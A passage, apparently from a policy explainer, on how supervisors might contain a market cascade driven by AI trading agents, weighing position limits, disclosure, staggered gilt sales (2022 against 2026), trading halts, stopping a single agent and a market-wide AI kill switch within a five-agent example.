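| A shared AI model is failing | Market-wide AI kill switch | Nobody yet has a tested system | Potentially severe |

A position limit restricts how much of an asset a trader may hold. In the five-agent market, a limit on B's debt could have prevented the forced sale at 98. But a stricter limit on M would have made things worse, because with a limit of 200 shares instead of 300, M would have stopped buying before C's sale. Supervisors therefore need to know whether a large trader is likely to sell in a crisis or to buy from those who do.

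Disclosure works more slowly. The Bank publishes totals so that firms can see risks that their own records don't show. A fund that learns how many others have made the same trade may decide to borrow less. But if all the funds learn this during a crisis, each has a reason to sell before the others, so regular publication in calm periods is safer than a sudden warning.

Staggered execution spreads sales over time, and recent events in the gilt market suggest that the pace of selling can matter as much as the total amount. In spring 2026, after conflict began in the Middle East, hedge funds sold large quantities of gilts over about a month, and the market kept working. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold about half as much before the Bank of England intervened, but they did so within a week, at roughly twice the weekly pace, and the market broke down.

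The sales in 2022 and 2026 differed in more than pace. The gilts sold in 2022 were more sensitive to interest rates, so the sellers passed on 80% as much interest-rate risk as in 2026 with half the volume. By 2026, LDI funds also held more cash and other liquid assets in reserve, and there were willing buyers. The comparison supports slower selling but can't show how much it helped. A five-day selling plan doesn't help a fund that must repay a loan today unless its lender agrees to wait.

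A trading halt gives people time to find errors and place new orders. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash shows how fast an exchange can act, but it covered only the futures contract, and the turmoil in individual shares lasted longer. A halt can also push selling to other venues. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect.

Stopping one faulty agent is less disruptive. EU rules require firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. The firm can usually act fastest, since it knows which orders belong to the agent. But stopping the agent leaves its holdings in place. If the agent was using futures to protect a share portfolio, the firm may be left with an unprotected position that someone must manage by hand.

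The market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised is the most drastic option. In the five-agent market, suppose again that only A, B and M use AI. If someone stops all three AI agents when bad news takes the price to 99, A and B can't sell. The price stays above the limits of C and D, so the cascade never starts. If someone uses the switch two sales later, when the price is 97, it removes M, the only buyer. C then has to sell, but nobody is left to buy the shares that M would have bought.

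Blocking only sales wouldn't solve the problem for long, because market makers buy expecting to sell again. It would be safer to stop only the agents that use the faulty model and make sure in advance that others are ready to trade in their place. That would require a current list of which agents use which model, and evidence that the replacements don't also depend on the faulty one.
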